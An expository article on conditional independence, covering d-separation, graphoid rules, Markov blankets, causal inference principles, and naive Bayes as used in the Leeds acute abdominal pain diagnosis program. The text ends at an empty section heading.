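# Conditional independence in causal and structural reasoning

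## What a conditional independence statement says, and how a graph records it

Two variables X and Y are conditionally independent given a third, Z, when someone who already knows Z can learn nothing more about X from Y. In the general population, for example, taller people tend to know more words, mainly because very short people tend to be children. Among nineteen-year-olds, the correlation between height and vocabulary almost disappears.

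Statisticians had used conditional independence in particular problems for decades before Dawid (1979), in *Conditional Independence in Statistical Theory*, made it a subject in its own right. Dawid showed that a few simple properties of the relation form a framework for much of statistical inference. In the 1980s the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several colleagues, who were working on programs that reason under uncertainty, connected those properties to diagrams of dots and arrows, so that a person or a program could read independences off a diagram. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach had already used the same relation in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956, to explain how a common cause accounts for a correlation.

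Nobody can write down or estimate a probability for every combination of a hundred variables, but the task becomes manageable if knowing a few of them makes most of the others irrelevant to one another. Causes also tend to leave recognisable patterns of independence in data, so independence is a kind of evidence about what causes what. Causal inference needs assumptions that representing probabilities compactly does not, and they are easy to forget because the same diagrams are used for both.

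### Two flips of an unknown coin

X and Y are independent, with no third variable in play, when for every pair of values

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y).

Conditional independence requires the same equation inside each group of cases that share a value of Z:

P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) P(Y | Z).

X ⟂ Y | Z means that X is independent of Y given Z. *Conditional Independence*, a chapter of University of Oxford lecture notes, gives five equivalent forms of this statement. One of them, P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z), means that once Z is known, Y doesn't help predict X. The equivalence guarantees that the reverse also holds, so X doesn't help predict Y once Z is known. Another form requires only that the joint probability be a product of two functions, f(X, Z) and g(Y, Z), neither of which has to be a probability. Each form must hold at every value of Z that can occur, so X and Y are not conditionally independent if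 they are associated at even one such value.

Suppose someone picks at random between two coins that look the same, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time, and flips the chosen coin twice. Before any flip, the chance of heads is 50%. After a first head, the coin is 90% likely to be the heads-heavy one, so the chance of a second head is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The first flip gives information about the second, although neither flip affects the other. If the person then learns that the coin is the heads-heavy one, the chance of heads on the second flip is 90% whatever the first flip showed, and the chance of two heads is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The flips are associated, but they are independent given the coin. In Reichenbach's terminology, the identity of the coin *screens off* one flip from the other.

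Rough knowledge of the coin would not have made the flips independent. If a label on the coin is wrong one time in five, someone who reads "heads-heavy" should expect a head on the first flip with probability 74%, and after seeing one should raise the probability for the second flip to 88%. The label removes only part of the association between the flips. The same happens in real data whenever the recorded variable is a noisy proxy for the one that screens off the association.

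Independence either holds or fails, but it can fail by a little or by a lot. Mutual information measures by how much:

I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) P(y)) ],

where the sum runs over all pairs of values. Under independence every ratio is 1 and every logarithm 0; otherwise the sum is positive. For the two flips, two heads and two tails have probability 0.41 each and the two mixed results 0.09 each, where independent flips would have 0.25 for all four. The sum comes to 0.32 bits. A full bit would mean that the first flip settled the second. Conditional mutual information, I(X; Y | Z), repeats the calculation inside each value of Z and averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that value. It is zero exactly when X ⟂ Y | Z, and so it is zero for the two flips given the coin.

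Mutual information detects dependence of any shape, while the ordinary correlation coefficient detects only straight-line relationships. *Causal Modeling, Especially Graphical Causal Models* (2011), another set of lecture notes, from Carnegie Mellon University, explains what the quantity means in practice. In a test of dependence against independence, the probability of error shrinks exponentially as the sample grows, at a rate given by the mutual information. At 0.32 bits, each further pair of flips from a freshly drawn coin cuts that probability by about a fifth in the long run. A dependence of 0.001 bits is just as real, but detecting it takes about 300 times as much data.

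### Shortening the chain rule

Conditional independence saves work because it lets people write a large joint probability as a product of small terms. Take five yes-or-no facts about a garden: whether it is the dry season, whether the sprinkler ran, whether it rained, whether the grass is wet, and whether someone who crossed the lawn has wet shoes. The chain rule of probability breaks up their joint distribution with no assumptions at all:

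P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season, sprinkler) × P(grass | season, sprinkler, rain) × P(shoes | season, sprinkler, rain, grass).

The terms need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 separate numbers. Most people would accept some shortcuts, though. Within a season, the sprinkler runs on a timer and pays no regard to the rain. The grass gets wet from the sprinkler or the rain, and the season has no further bearing on it. The shoes get wet from the grass. Under those three assumptions the product shrinks to

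P(season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(rain | season) × P(grass | sprinkler, rain) × P(shoes | grass),

which needs 1 + 2 + 2 + 4 + 2 = 11 numbers. This is a *factorisation*, and it is valid only if the independences behind it are true.

The graph of the garden records the same thing. It has an arrow into each variable from the variables that its term conditions on:

season → sprinkler, season → rain, sprinkler → grass, rain → grass, grass → shoes.

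A variable's *parents* are the variables with arrows into it, its *children* are the variables its own arrows point to, and its *descendants* are all the variables that can be reached from it by following arrows forward. Following the arrows never leads back to the starting variable, so the graph is usually called a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989), in *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, use a graph of exactly this shape and number its variables 1 to 5.

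The garden graph has five variables, which form ten pairs, and five arrows, so five pairs have no arrow. Each missing arrow is an assumption. Leaving out the arrow between sprinkler and rain assumes that nobody checks the forecast before setting the timer, leaving out the one from season to grass assumes that autumn dew doesn't wet the grass, and leaving out the one from rain to shoes assumes that nobody stepped in a puddle on the way to the lawn. *Causal Inference Sequence Part II*, an online tutorial on graphical models, compares a graph with an arrow between every pair to a regression with one free parameter for every group in the data. Such a graph fits any distribution and therefore assumes nothing. Someone inspecting a graph should spend most of the time on the pairs that have no arrow between them.

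The reduction in storage grows quickly with the number of variables. Geiger and Pearl (1990) give the extreme case of n independent yes-or-no variables, where a program that ignores the independence must store a table of 2ⁿ entries. For twenty variables, that is over a million entries, when twenty numbers would be enough. If no variable has more than three parents, twenty variables need at most 160 numbers. Factorisation also lets people estimate each factor separately, provided the factors share no parameters. For example, the probability of wet shoes given wet grass can be estimated from a survey that didn't record the weather.

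### Chain, common cause and collider

The arrows between three variables in a row can form a chain, a common cause or a collider, and every larger graph is a combination of these.

In a *chain*, A → B → C, A affects C only through B. Suppose one clerk copies a yes-or-no message and gets it wrong 10% of the time, and a second clerk copies the first clerk's copy with the same error rate. If "yes" and "no" are equally common in the original messages, the original and the final copy agree 82% of the time. But once you know what the first copy says, knowing the original doesn't help you predict the final copy. So A and C are associated, but A ⟂ C | B.

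In a *common cause*, A ← B → C, the middle variable influences both of the others. In the example of the coin and its two flips, A and C are associated, but A ⟂ C | B, as with the clerks. In both examples, the middle variable takes its two values equally often, and each outer variable matches it 90% of the time, independently of whether the other does. Every combination of the three values therefore has the same probability in both examples, so no amount of data on the three variables would be enough to determine which process produced it.

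A *collider*, A → B ← C, behaves the opposite way. Suppose two fair coins are flipped independently, and a bell rings if either shows heads. The bell rings three times in four, and when it rings, each coin has a two-in-three chance of showing heads. If someone who has heard the bell sees that the first coin shows tails, the second must show heads. If the first shows heads, the second has a 50% chance of heads. Knowing that the bell rang therefore makes each coin informative about the other. When the bell is silent, both coins must show tails, so looking at one adds no information about the other. Averaged over both cases, the conditional mutual information between the coins given the bell is 0.19 bits, while their mutual information without conditioning on the bell is zero.

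A report of the bell from a neighbour who sometimes mishears it would have the same effect, but weaker, because the report is a descendant of the collider. Restricting a dataset to occasions when the bell rang would also have this effect, even if the dataset's users did not know how the cases were selected.

Two variables can therefore be independent overall and associated within groups, or the reverse. The University of Oxford notes give a real example from 674 murder cases in Florida between 1976 and 1987. Overall, 11% of white defendants and 8% of black defendants received a death sentence, so sentencing looks nearly independent of the defendant's race. But among cases with a white victim, 53 of 467 white defendants (11%) and 11 of 48 black defendants (23%) were sentenced to death. Among cases with a black victim, the figures were none of 16 and 4 of 143. The overall comparison and the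 comparison by victim's race are both correct, but they address separate questions, and the reader can't tell from the arithmetic which question matters.

### d-separation, run on the garden

In a larger graph, two variables may have several paths between them, each with its own mixture of chains, common causes and colliders. *d-separation* (the d stands for "directional") is the rule for combining them. To find out whether a graph implies that X and Y are independent given a set of variables Z:

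1. List every path between X and Y, ignoring which way the arrows point and never visiting a variable twice.
2. Go along each path and look at the variables between its ends. One at which two arrows meet head to head is a collider on that path. It blocks the path unless the collider itself, or one of its descendants, is in Z. Any other variable blocks the path if it is in Z.
3. A single blocking variable blocks the whole path. If every path has one, Z d-separates X from Y, and the graph implies X ⟂ Y | Z.

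A variable can be a collider on one path and a non-collider on another, so each path needs its own check. In the garden example, exactly two paths connect the variables in each pair below.

| Pair | Held fixed | First path | Second path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sprinkler, rain | nothing | through season: open | through grass: blocked, collider | associated |
| sprinkler, rain | season | through season: blocked | through grass: blocked, collider | independent |
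| sprinkler, rain | season and shoes | through season: blocked | through grass: open, because shoes descend from grass | associated |
| season, shoes | sprinkler | through sprinkler: blocked | through rain: open | associated |
| season, shoes | grass | through sprinkler and grass: blocked | through rain and grass: blocked | independent |

People get the third row wrong. Sprinkler and rain are independent when only the season is held fixed, but holding one more thing fixed makes them dependent again. A person with wet shoes who finds that the sprinkler was off all day has good reason to think it rained. Extra information can create an association as well as remove one, so "control for everything available" is a bad rule.

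"Independent" in the last column is a guarantee, while "associated" means only that the graph allows an association. Verma and Pearl (1988) proved in *Causal Networks* that every d-separation in a graph is a true independence in every distribution that factorises along the graph. Pearl and colleagues add that d-separation finds every independence that follows from the graph's assumptions, and that a computer can check for it quickly even on large graphs. They also report that every graph has at least one distribution whose independences are exactly the ones d-separation finds.

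A related rule dates from the early twentieth century, when the geneticist Sewall Wright worked out how to calculate the correlation between two variables in a system of linear equations. He multiplied the coefficients along each path and added up the products, leaving out any path that contains a collider. According to the Carnegie Mellon notes, leaving out those paths seems mysterious until one sees that they are the blocked ones.

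d-separation can miss independences that come from strict determinism. If the sprinkler's setting alone fixed whether the grass was wet, then anyone who knew the setting would know the state of the grass, and the rain could add nothing about the shoes. The path from rain through grass to shoes nevertheless counts as open when only the sprinkler is in Z. Pearl and colleagues describe an extended rule that lets a variable block a path if Z determines its value.

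### Deriving one independence from others

One can also derive conditional independence statements from one another without a graph. Dawid set out the basic rules, and Pearl and the computer scientist Azaria Paz later gave the name *graphoid* to any relation that obeys all five rules below. In the table, Y and W together mean the pair treated as a single variable, and each letter can stand for a set of variables.

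| Rule | From | One may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | X ⟂ Y given Z | Y ⟂ X given Z |
| Decomposition | X ⟂ (Y and W) given Z | X ⟂ Y given Z |
| Weak union | X ⟂ (Y and W) given Z | X ⟂ W given (Y and Z) |
| Contraction | X ⟂ Y given Z, and X ⟂ W given (Y and Z) | X ⟂ (Y and W) given Z |
| Intersection | X ⟂ W given (Y and Z), and X ⟂ Y given (W and Z) | X ⟂ (Y and W) given Z |

The first four hold in every probability distribution and have short proofs. For contraction, the first premise gives P(X | Y, Z) = P(X | Z) and the second gives P(X | Y, W, Z) = P(X | Y, Z), so P(X | Y, W, Z) = P(X | Z), which is the conclusion. As Pearl and colleagues explain, weak union and contraction mean roughly that learning an irrelevant fact should not change the relevance of anything else.

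They pose a small exercise, which in the garden's terms is to determine whether the graph implies that rain and shoes are independent given the season, the sprinkler and the grass. It does. The graph encodes the assumption that, given the grass, shoes are independent of season, sprinkler and rain together. Weak union moves season and sprinkler into the conditioning set, leaving shoes ⟂ rain, and symmetry lets us swap the two. d-separation gives the same answer more quickly, since the grass blocks every path to the shoes.

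X ⟂ Y and X ⟂ W do not together imply X ⟂ (Y and W), so that rule is not on the list. For example, let Y and W be independent flips of fair coins, and let X record whether they match. Neither coin alone helps predict X, but together they determine it. A search that tests variables one at a time for relevance to X would discard both coins.

The intersection rule is the only rule here that needs a condition. It holds if every combination of values has positive probability, and it can fail otherwise. Suppose we flip a fair coin and write the result on three cards, X, Y and W, and leave Z empty. Once we know Y, W tells us nothing more about X, so X ⟂ W | Y. By the same reasoning, X ⟂ Y | W. The intersection rule would then imply that X is independent of Y and W together, but either of them determines X. The rule fails because some combinations, such as heads on X with tails on Y, are impossible.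 If copying errors make every combination possible, at least one of the two premises becomes false.

This matters in practice because databases often hold the same quantity twice, for example as a date of birth and an age. A procedure that drops each variable if the others make it redundant may drop both.

Pearl and Paz conjectured that the first four rules were complete, meaning that every valid inference about conditional independence could be derived from them. Milan Studený proved them wrong, and later showed that no finite list of such rules is complete. The four rules do suffice when the starting assumptions are those a graph provides, namely that each variable is independent of the earlier ones given its parents. From these assumptions, the rules yield exactly the independences that d-separation identifies.

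A directed graph cannot always display exactly the independences that hold. The two coins and whether they match are pairwise independent, but any directed graph on these three variables that displays all three independences also falsely implies that the two coins together give no information about whether they match. Verma and Pearl therefore require only that every independence a graph displays be true, and allow the graph to omit some true ones.

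### The variables worth keeping

A *Markov blanket* of a variable is a set of other variables that, once known, makes it independent of all the rest, so nothing outside the set improves a prediction of the variable. Pearl and colleagues show that a variable's parents, its children and its children's other parents always form one. For the sprinkler, these are the season (a parent), the grass (a child) and the rain (the grass's other parent). The predictor doesn't need the shoes, because they only give information about the grass, whose state is already known.

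Rain is in the sprinkler's Markov blanket, although it is neither a cause nor an effect of the sprinkler. The blanket includes the grass, which is a collider, and conditioning on it opens the path between the sprinkler and rain. A wet lawn is strong evidence that the sprinkler ran if the day was cloudless, but hardly any evidence if there was a storm. In a chain, where no variable has more than one parent, the blanket of a variable in the middle is just its two neighbours.

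The three cards show that a variable can have more than one minimal Markov blanket. Y alone is a blanket for X, and so is W alone. If all joint probabilities are positive, such duplicates cannot occur, and the minimal blanket is unique.

A variable's Markov blanket is useful for predicting that variable, but being in the blanket doesn't show that something has a causal influence on it. For example, wet grass helps predict whether the sprinkler ran, but pouring a bucket of water on the lawn will not turn the sprinkler on.

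### What the arrows mean

The arrows described so far need not stand for causes. Verma and Pearl describe a recipe that makes a correct graph from any ordering of the variables. For each variable in turn, one finds a smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the remaining earlier ones, and draws arrows from that set to it. With the order "first coin, second coin, bell", the recipe gives two arrows into the bell and none between the coins. With the order "bell, first coin, second coin", it gives an arrow from the bell to the first coin, and then arrows from both of these to the second, because anyone who knows about the bell can still learn about one coin from the other. This second graph represents the distribution correctly even though its arrows run from the bell to the coins that set it off, but it doesn't show that the coins are independent.

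A causal order is therefore useful even to people with no interest in causes. Pearl (2019), in *Section in Stuart Russell’s Chapter 13 Probabilistic Reasoning*, notes that ordering variables from causes to effects keeps graphs compact and makes the probabilities easier to judge. For example, most people find it easier to say how likely a bell is to ring when a coin shows heads than how likely the second coin is to show heads when the bell has rung and the first coin shows tails.

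In a *causal graph*, an arrow from X to Y means that X influences Y by some route that does not run through the other variables in the graph. The notation do(X = x) stands for setting X to x from outside. To calculate the result, one deletes the arrows into X, fixes its value and leaves every other mechanism as it was. Intervening in this way can distinguish the clerks from the coin, which no observation of the three variables could do. Changing the original message to "yes" makes a final "yes" 82% likely, just as seeing an original "yes" does. Turning the first flip over to show heads leaves the chance of heads on the second at 50%, although *seeing* heads on the first would have raised it to 82%.

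Poole and Mackworth's *Probabilistic Causal Models*, a textbook section, makes the point with a sprinkler similar to the one above. Someone who finds the sprinkler on learns something about the season that they wouldn't learn by switching it on themselves. The Carnegie Mellon notes use an example about coursework. Suppose a student's effort in a course depends on the term's workload and on how much the student enjoys statistics, and that enjoyment also affected the grade in last term's course. Effort is then a collider. Among students who put in equal effort this term, those with heavier workloads probably enjoy the subject more, and so probably had better grades last term. This term's workload therefore helps predict last term's grade among these students, even though changing the workload couldn't alter that grade.

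### From associations to causes and back

Drawing causal conclusions from data requires principles that connect probabilities with causes. The oldest still in use is Reichenbach's *common cause principle*. According to this principle, if two events A and B occur together more often than they would by chance, then either one causes the other or some earlier event C causes both. If C causes both, then A and B are independent given that C happened and also given that it did not, and C makes each of them more likely. These conditions mathematically imply that A and B are correlated, and in this sense the common cause explains the correlation.

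Reichenbach's own example was a travelling theatre company whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to the example. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor has an 80% chance of falling ill when the food is bad and a 10% chance otherwise, so each is ill on 17% of nights. Both are ill on 7.3% of nights, compared with 2.9% if their illnesses were independent. An observer may infer from the excess that the illnesses share a cause. This inference concerns the general pattern, not any particular night. When both actors are ill, there is an 88% chance that the food was bad and a 12% chance that they fell ill by coincidence.

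The principle holds only under certain conditions, several of which the encyclopedia spells out. If there are two common causes, holding one fixed leaves the correlation due to the other. Conditioning on a crude version of the common cause, such as "high" or "low" instead of a measured quantity, usually leaves some association, as the unreliable label did with the coins. Two series that both rise over time, such as sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, will be correlated even without any causal link. An association that comes from selecting cases on a collider needs no common cause, and some correlations between measurement results on entangled particles have no local common cause that screens them off.

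Under the *causal Markov condition*, the modern successor to Reichenbach's principle, each variable is independent of all variables that are not its effects, given its direct causes. Equivalently, every d-separation in the true causal graph corresponds to an independence in the probability distribution. Reichenbach's principle follows because two associated variables must be connected by a path without colliders, and if neither variable causes the other, that path must pass through a common cause.

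The causal Markov condition presupposes that the graph includes every common cause of its variables, which is called *causal sufficiency*. The graph may omit other causes. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the condition holds if each variable is a function of its direct causes plus an error term, and the error terms are independent of one another. This proof justifies the condition less than it seems to, because the reason for expecting causally unrelated errors to be independent is itself the common cause principle. A better argument is that randomised trials already depend on the condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* attributes this argument to the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines. Choosing at random who gets a drug removes every other cause of getting it. If recovery is still associated with the drug, researchers conclude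 that the drug affects recovery, and this inference requires a special case of the condition.

The causal Markov condition lets us infer some kind of causal connection from an association, but it doesn't let us infer the absence of a connection from independence, because an arrow in the graph may make no difference. That inference requires *faithfulness*, the assumption that the data contain no independences beyond those the causal graph implies. Under faithfulness, if two variables are independent, neither causes the other and they share no cause. The assumption rules out two influences that exactly cancel, as they nearly do in a room with a good thermostat. The encyclopedia treats faithfulness as a rule of method, a preference for structures that imply the observed independences over structures that merely permit them.

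Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives an example that combines the principles. Suppose anxiety and body weight are uncorrelated in some population, but each is correlated with high blood pressure. By faithfulness, anxiety and weight have no causal connection. By the causal Markov condition, each has some causal connection with blood pressure. If blood pressure caused anxiety, whatever links weight to blood pressure would also link weight to anxiety, and the two would be correlated. By the same argument, blood pressure doesn't cause weight. That leaves anxiety → blood pressure ← weight, a causal conclusion drawn from correlations without an experiment or any information about which came first.

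The conclusion depends on blood pressure being a collider. If anxiety and weight had been correlated but independent given blood pressure, the data would have fitted a chain in either direction or a common cause equally well. Reichenbach had hoped to find the direction of causation in the common-cause pattern, but the collider pattern is the one that orients the arrows.

The conclusion also depends on causal sufficiency. Papineau supposes that social class affects both anxiety and blood pressure, and that anxiety has no effect on blood pressure. If the study did not record class, its three variables would show the same correlations as before, and the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that anxiety raises blood pressure.

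## Predicting a diagnosis: naive Bayes and acute abdominal pain

Unrecorded common causes do less harm to prediction than to causal inference. A doctor diagnosing a disease needs symptoms that usually accompany it, whatever the causal links among them. Around 1970 the surgeon F. T. de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds wrote a computer program to diagnose patients with acute abdominal pain. It multiplied probabilities as if symptoms were independent given the disease. Several of the symptoms are not, but the program still made fewer mistakes than the surgeons in a 1971 trial.

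### The trial in Leeds

Abdominal pain counts as acute if it began within the past week. In *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, Hasman explains that the problem suited a computer because a short list of conditions covers nearly all patients, doctors diagnose them mostly from symptoms and a physical examination, and surgeons usually learn the true diagnosis by operating. The program chose among seven diagnoses, including appendicitis, a perforated ulcer and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors found no apparent cause.

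Hasman credits the team with unusual care over its data. They checked whether doctors would interpret each finding the same way, and dropped the findings on which doctors differed too much. They took the program's probabilities from the records of real patients. The program did significantly worse when they used clinicians' estimates instead.

The trial covered 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. A registrar, a mid-ranking doctor, examined each patient, and the researchers entered the findings into the computer. They withheld the computer's output from the clinical team so that it couldn't affect treatment, and later compared every diagnosis with the final one.

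| Source of the diagnosis | Correct |
|---|---|
| Program | 91.8% |
| Most senior clinician to see the patient | 79.6% |
| Registrars | 77.0% |
| House surgeons, the most junior doctors (266 patients) | 72.2% |

Diagnosing every patient with non-specific pain would have been right 49% of the time. The senior clinicians had an advantage over the program because they often saw the patient some hours later, when the signs were clearer. Even so, the program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis, and the clinicians recognised 75. The clinicians also mistook non-specific pain for appendicitis in 27 patients, compared with six for the program. Of the program's 25 failures, eight involved patients whose condition was not among its seven diagnoses, and two involved patients whose findings the doctors could not agree on. The main reason for caution is that the developers tested their own program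 in their own hospital.

### From Bayes' theorem to 216 numbers

Let D be a disease and F₁, …, Fₙ the patient's findings. Bayes' theorem gives

P(D | F₁, …, Fₙ) = P(D) P(F₁, …, Fₙ | D) / P(F₁, …, Fₙ).

The prior probability P(D) is easy to estimate. As Bland, in *The Bayesian approach to computer-aided diagnosis*, points out, it is just the proportion of past patients with that diagnosis. The difficult term is P(F₁, …, Fₙ | D), the probability that someone with the disease has this exact combination of findings. The chain rule turns it into

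P(F₁ | D) × P(F₂ | D, F₁) × … × P(Fₙ | D, F₁, …, Fₙ₋₁).

If the findings are independent given the disease, the earlier findings drop out of every term, which leaves

P(D | F₁, …, Fₙ) ∝ P(D) × P(F₁ | D) × P(F₂ | D) × … × P(Fₙ | D).

The program calculates this product for each disease and divides each product by their total, so that the probabilities add up to 1. This method is called *naive Bayes*. In its graph, the disease is a common cause, with an arrow to every finding and no arrows between findings.

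With seven diagnoses and 30 yes-or-no findings, naive Bayes needs 7 × 30 = 210 probabilities for the findings and six for the diagnoses (the seventh follows from the other six), or 216 in all. Without the assumption of conditional independence, each diagnosis needs a probability for every one of the 2³⁰ combinations of findings, for a total of 7 × 2³⁰ − 1, or about 7.5 billion. Spicer (1980), in *Test reduction*, put the number of possible patterns in de Dombal's own set of findings at about 10¹⁷. The world then had about four billion people, so no hospital could collect enough cases to estimate those frequencies directly. According to Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, most researchers on artificial intelligence in medicine had rejected Bayesian methods because they saw only two options, an impossible number of parameters or "absurd" independence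 assumptions.

Spicer works through a small example from Northwick Park Hospital, where doctors recorded three findings in patients with abdominal pain: whether the pain was moderate or severe, whether it was getting better or worse, and whether the patient showed guarding, a tensing of the abdominal muscles. One possible patient has moderate pain that is getting worse, with guarding. Among patients who turned out to need admission, these findings had frequencies of 0.661, 0.395 and 0.789, which multiply to 0.206. Among patients who did not, the product is 0.904 × 0.173 × 0.125 = 0.0195. About 60% of all the patients needed admission, so naive Bayes gives a 94% probability that this patient needs it. The observed frequencies of all three findings together, 0.183 and 0.029 in the two groups, give 91%.

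Naive Bayes leads to the same decision as the observed frequencies for seven of the eight possible patterns. The exception is severe pain that is getting better, without guarding, where naive Bayes gives 48% and the observed frequencies give 66%. But Spicer's figures imply that only 14 patients had that pattern, so the 66% could easily be the worse estimate.

### Which findings the program can ignore

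In the naive Bayes graph, the disease's Markov blanket consists of all the findings. The program can ignore a finding only if it is equally common under all seven diagnoses. Such a finding has no arrow from the disease and multiplies every product by the same number.

A program that used the true graph might be able to ignore more. Suppose disease causes guarding, and rigidity of the abdomen depends only on guarding (disease → guarding → rigidity). Once guarding is known, rigidity gives no further information about the disease, but naive Bayes still multiplies in its likelihood. Spicer gives guarding, rigidity and rebound tenderness (pain when the examiner's hand lifts off) as examples of dependent findings, and adds that some clinicians might not regard rigidity as distinct from guarding. If doctors record guarding unreliably, though, rigidity becomes informative again, for the same reason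 that a coin's two flips remained associated given an unreliable label.

Findings can also depend on one another without being near-duplicates. Severe appendicitis tends to produce more of the typical signs than mild appendicitis, so the signs are correlated even among patients who all have the disease. Doctors created the category "non-specific pain" for convenience, and in Leeds it included a few patients with urinary infections, so signs of infection will tend to occur together within it.

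### Counting one symptom twice

The error from treating dependent findings as independent is easiest to see with two diagnoses, using odds instead of probabilities. The *likelihood ratio* of a finding is its probability under one diagnosis divided by its probability under the other. Naive Bayes starts with the prior odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each finding.

Suppose a symptom has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of appendicitis, and the record contains it twice under different names. If the odds of appendicitis were 1 to 2 beforehand, the correct odds are 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. Naive Bayes multiplies by 3 twice and gets 9 to 2, or 82%. Appendicitis is the more likely diagnosis either way. If the odds were 1 to 5 beforehand, the correct odds are 3 to 5, or 37.5%, but double counting gives 9 to 5, or 64%, which changes the diagnosis to appendicitis.

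For this symptom, a second count changes the diagnosis only when the correct probability of appendicitis lies between 25% and 50%. Below 25%, another factor of 3 still leaves the odds less than even, and above 50%, appendicitis was already the more likely diagnosis. More copies widen the range. With five, prior odds of 1 to 5 become 243 to 5, a probability of 98%. Double counting usually makes a program overconfident because it exaggerates the evidence, whether for or against a disease. Findings that tend to exclude one another within a disease can make it underconfident.

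### Right diagnosis, wrong probability

Domingos and Pazzani (1997), in *On the Optimality of the Simple Bayesian Classifier under Zero-One Loss*, explain how naive Bayes can choose well even when its probabilities are badly wrong. Zero-one loss counts every wrong choice equally, regardless of confidence. With two classes, naive Bayes therefore makes the best possible choice for a case whenever its estimate is on the same side of 50% as the true probability. For example, if the true probability is 51% and the estimate is 99%, it still makes the best choice.

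They apply this to a duplicated finding. Two classes are equally common, A and C are independent findings given the class, and B is an exact copy of A. Let p be the probability of the first class given A alone, and q its probability given C alone. The best rule chooses the first class when q > 1 − p. Naive Bayes, which counts A twice, chooses it when

q > (1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

On a plot of p against q, the two rules disagree only in two narrow regions that together cover about a tenth of the square. The patient whose diagnosis flipped falls in one of them. The likelihood ratio of 3 gives p = 0.75, and the odds of 1 to 5 from the rest of the evidence give q = 1/6. At that value of p, the best rule requires q to exceed 0.25, while naive Bayes requires only 0.1.

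Domingos and Pazzani also prove that naive Bayes chooses optimally in half the volume of the space formed by the true probability and the two naive scores. They take this as a sign of how widely the method applies, but it is weak support because a score unrelated to the truth would also fall on the correct side half the time. The theorem shows that independence isn't necessary for good choices, but we need data to learn how often the choices are good in practice.

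Their data are fairly convincing. They compared naive Bayes with three leading methods of the time on 28 public data sets, many of them medical. It was more accurate than C4.5, a program that builds decision trees, on 19 data sets and less accurate on nine. Its average accuracy was 79.1%, against 76.2% to 77.6% for the other three methods. It did this well even though many of the data sets had strong dependences between attributes. The average strength of dependence explained at most 4% of the variation in how naive Bayes performed relative to each of the other methods.

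This is partly because a method with fewer numbers to estimate makes smaller errors. Domingos and Pazzani generated artificial problems for which decision rules were the right kind of model, so that C4.5 would reach 100% accuracy given enough examples, while naive Bayes would stay wrong about a third of the time. Naive Bayes was still more accurate with up to 1,000 training examples.

Something similar may have happened with abdominal pain. In *Bayesian diagnostic probabilities without assuming independence of symptoms*, Gammerman and Thatcher used statistical tests to select the symptoms most relevant to each disease, then estimated probabilities without treating those symptoms as independent. CLRC, a machine-learning centre at Royal Holloway, University of London, reports results for this approach on 6,387 patients, with 33 symptoms and nine possible diagnoses. The approach was right 65%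 of the time, compared with 74% for naive Bayes and 76% for consultants. Dropping the false assumption of independence didn't guarantee better diagnoses, though the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because the two methods also select symptoms differently.

Naive Bayes fails on some problems however much data it has. Domingos and Pazzani prove that it can learn any rule of the form "all of these conditions hold" or "at least one of them holds", provided cases of the class are not extremely rare. But it makes mistakes on some rules that count conditions, such as "at least three of these seven". It also can't learn whether two coins match, since neither coin is informative alone.

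### When the probability itself matters

A doctor often needs to know how probable a disease is, as well as which diagnosis is most likely. Suppose that giving a dangerous treatment to someone without the disease does three times as much harm as withholding it from someone who has it. The treatment is then worth giving only if the probability of disease exceeds 75%. Naive Bayes gave 82% to the patient whose chance of appendicitis was 60%, so the diagnosis would be right but the patient would get a treatment that should be withheld. Spicer pointed out in 1980 that the independence assumption gives useful results as long as only the order of the diagnoses matters, but that anyone who weighs the probabilities by the harm of each error needs accurate ones. Domingos and Pazzani left the case where some errors are worse than others to future work.

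An error in the program's odds that leaves the diagnosis correct can also make it wrong once other evidence is added. Suppose the same patient has a blood test, independent of the symptoms given the disease, with a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The correct odds fall from 3:2 to 1:2, a probability of 33%. The program's odds fall from 9:2 to 3:2, a probability of 60%, so its diagnosis is now wrong. A doctor can likewise count the symptoms twice by forming an opinion from them and then treating the program's output, which is based on the same symptoms, as new evidence.

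### Repairing the model

The simplest repair is to delete one of two overlapping findings, but merging them keeps more information. Guarding and rigidity, for example, become a single finding with four values: neither, guarding only, rigidity only, or both. This adds one number per diagnosis, so the total rises from 216 to 223. Merging also solves the matching coins problem. Domingos and Pazzani found that merging raised accuracy from 46% to 100% on a version of that problem with six irrelevant attributes added.

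They found that the most strongly dependent pair is not always the best one to merge. On a data set of chess endgames, naive Bayes was right 86.8% of the time. Merging the most dependent pair raised this to 90.3%, while merging the pair that most improved accuracy on held-out training cases raised it to 93.4%. In an artificial example, merging the most dependent pair made the classifier worse, while merging the least dependent pair made it better. This fits their theory, since a strong dependence does not harm the choice of class if it never pushes an estimate across 50%.

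Another repair is to add arrows between findings. Domingos and Pazzani describe work by Friedman, Geiger and Goldszmidt, who found that unrestricted graphs tended not to improve on naive Bayes and were sometimes much less accurate. They got the best results by letting each finding depend on the class and at most one other finding. For the 30 findings and seven diagnoses, such a model needs at most 419 numbers, far fewer than 7.5 billion.

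*Recalibration* corrects the model's output without changing the model. If 60% of the patients to whom a program gives a probability of 82% turn out to have the disease, the corrected program reports 60%. Recalibration requires a new set of patients with known diagnoses. It also can't distinguish a patient whose 82% comes from a duplicated symptom from one whose 82% comes from independent findings. If the correction always turns a higher score into a higher probability, it leaves patients in the same order, so a hospital that ranks them for its last free bed will still rank some patients wrongly.

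### The program in other hospitals

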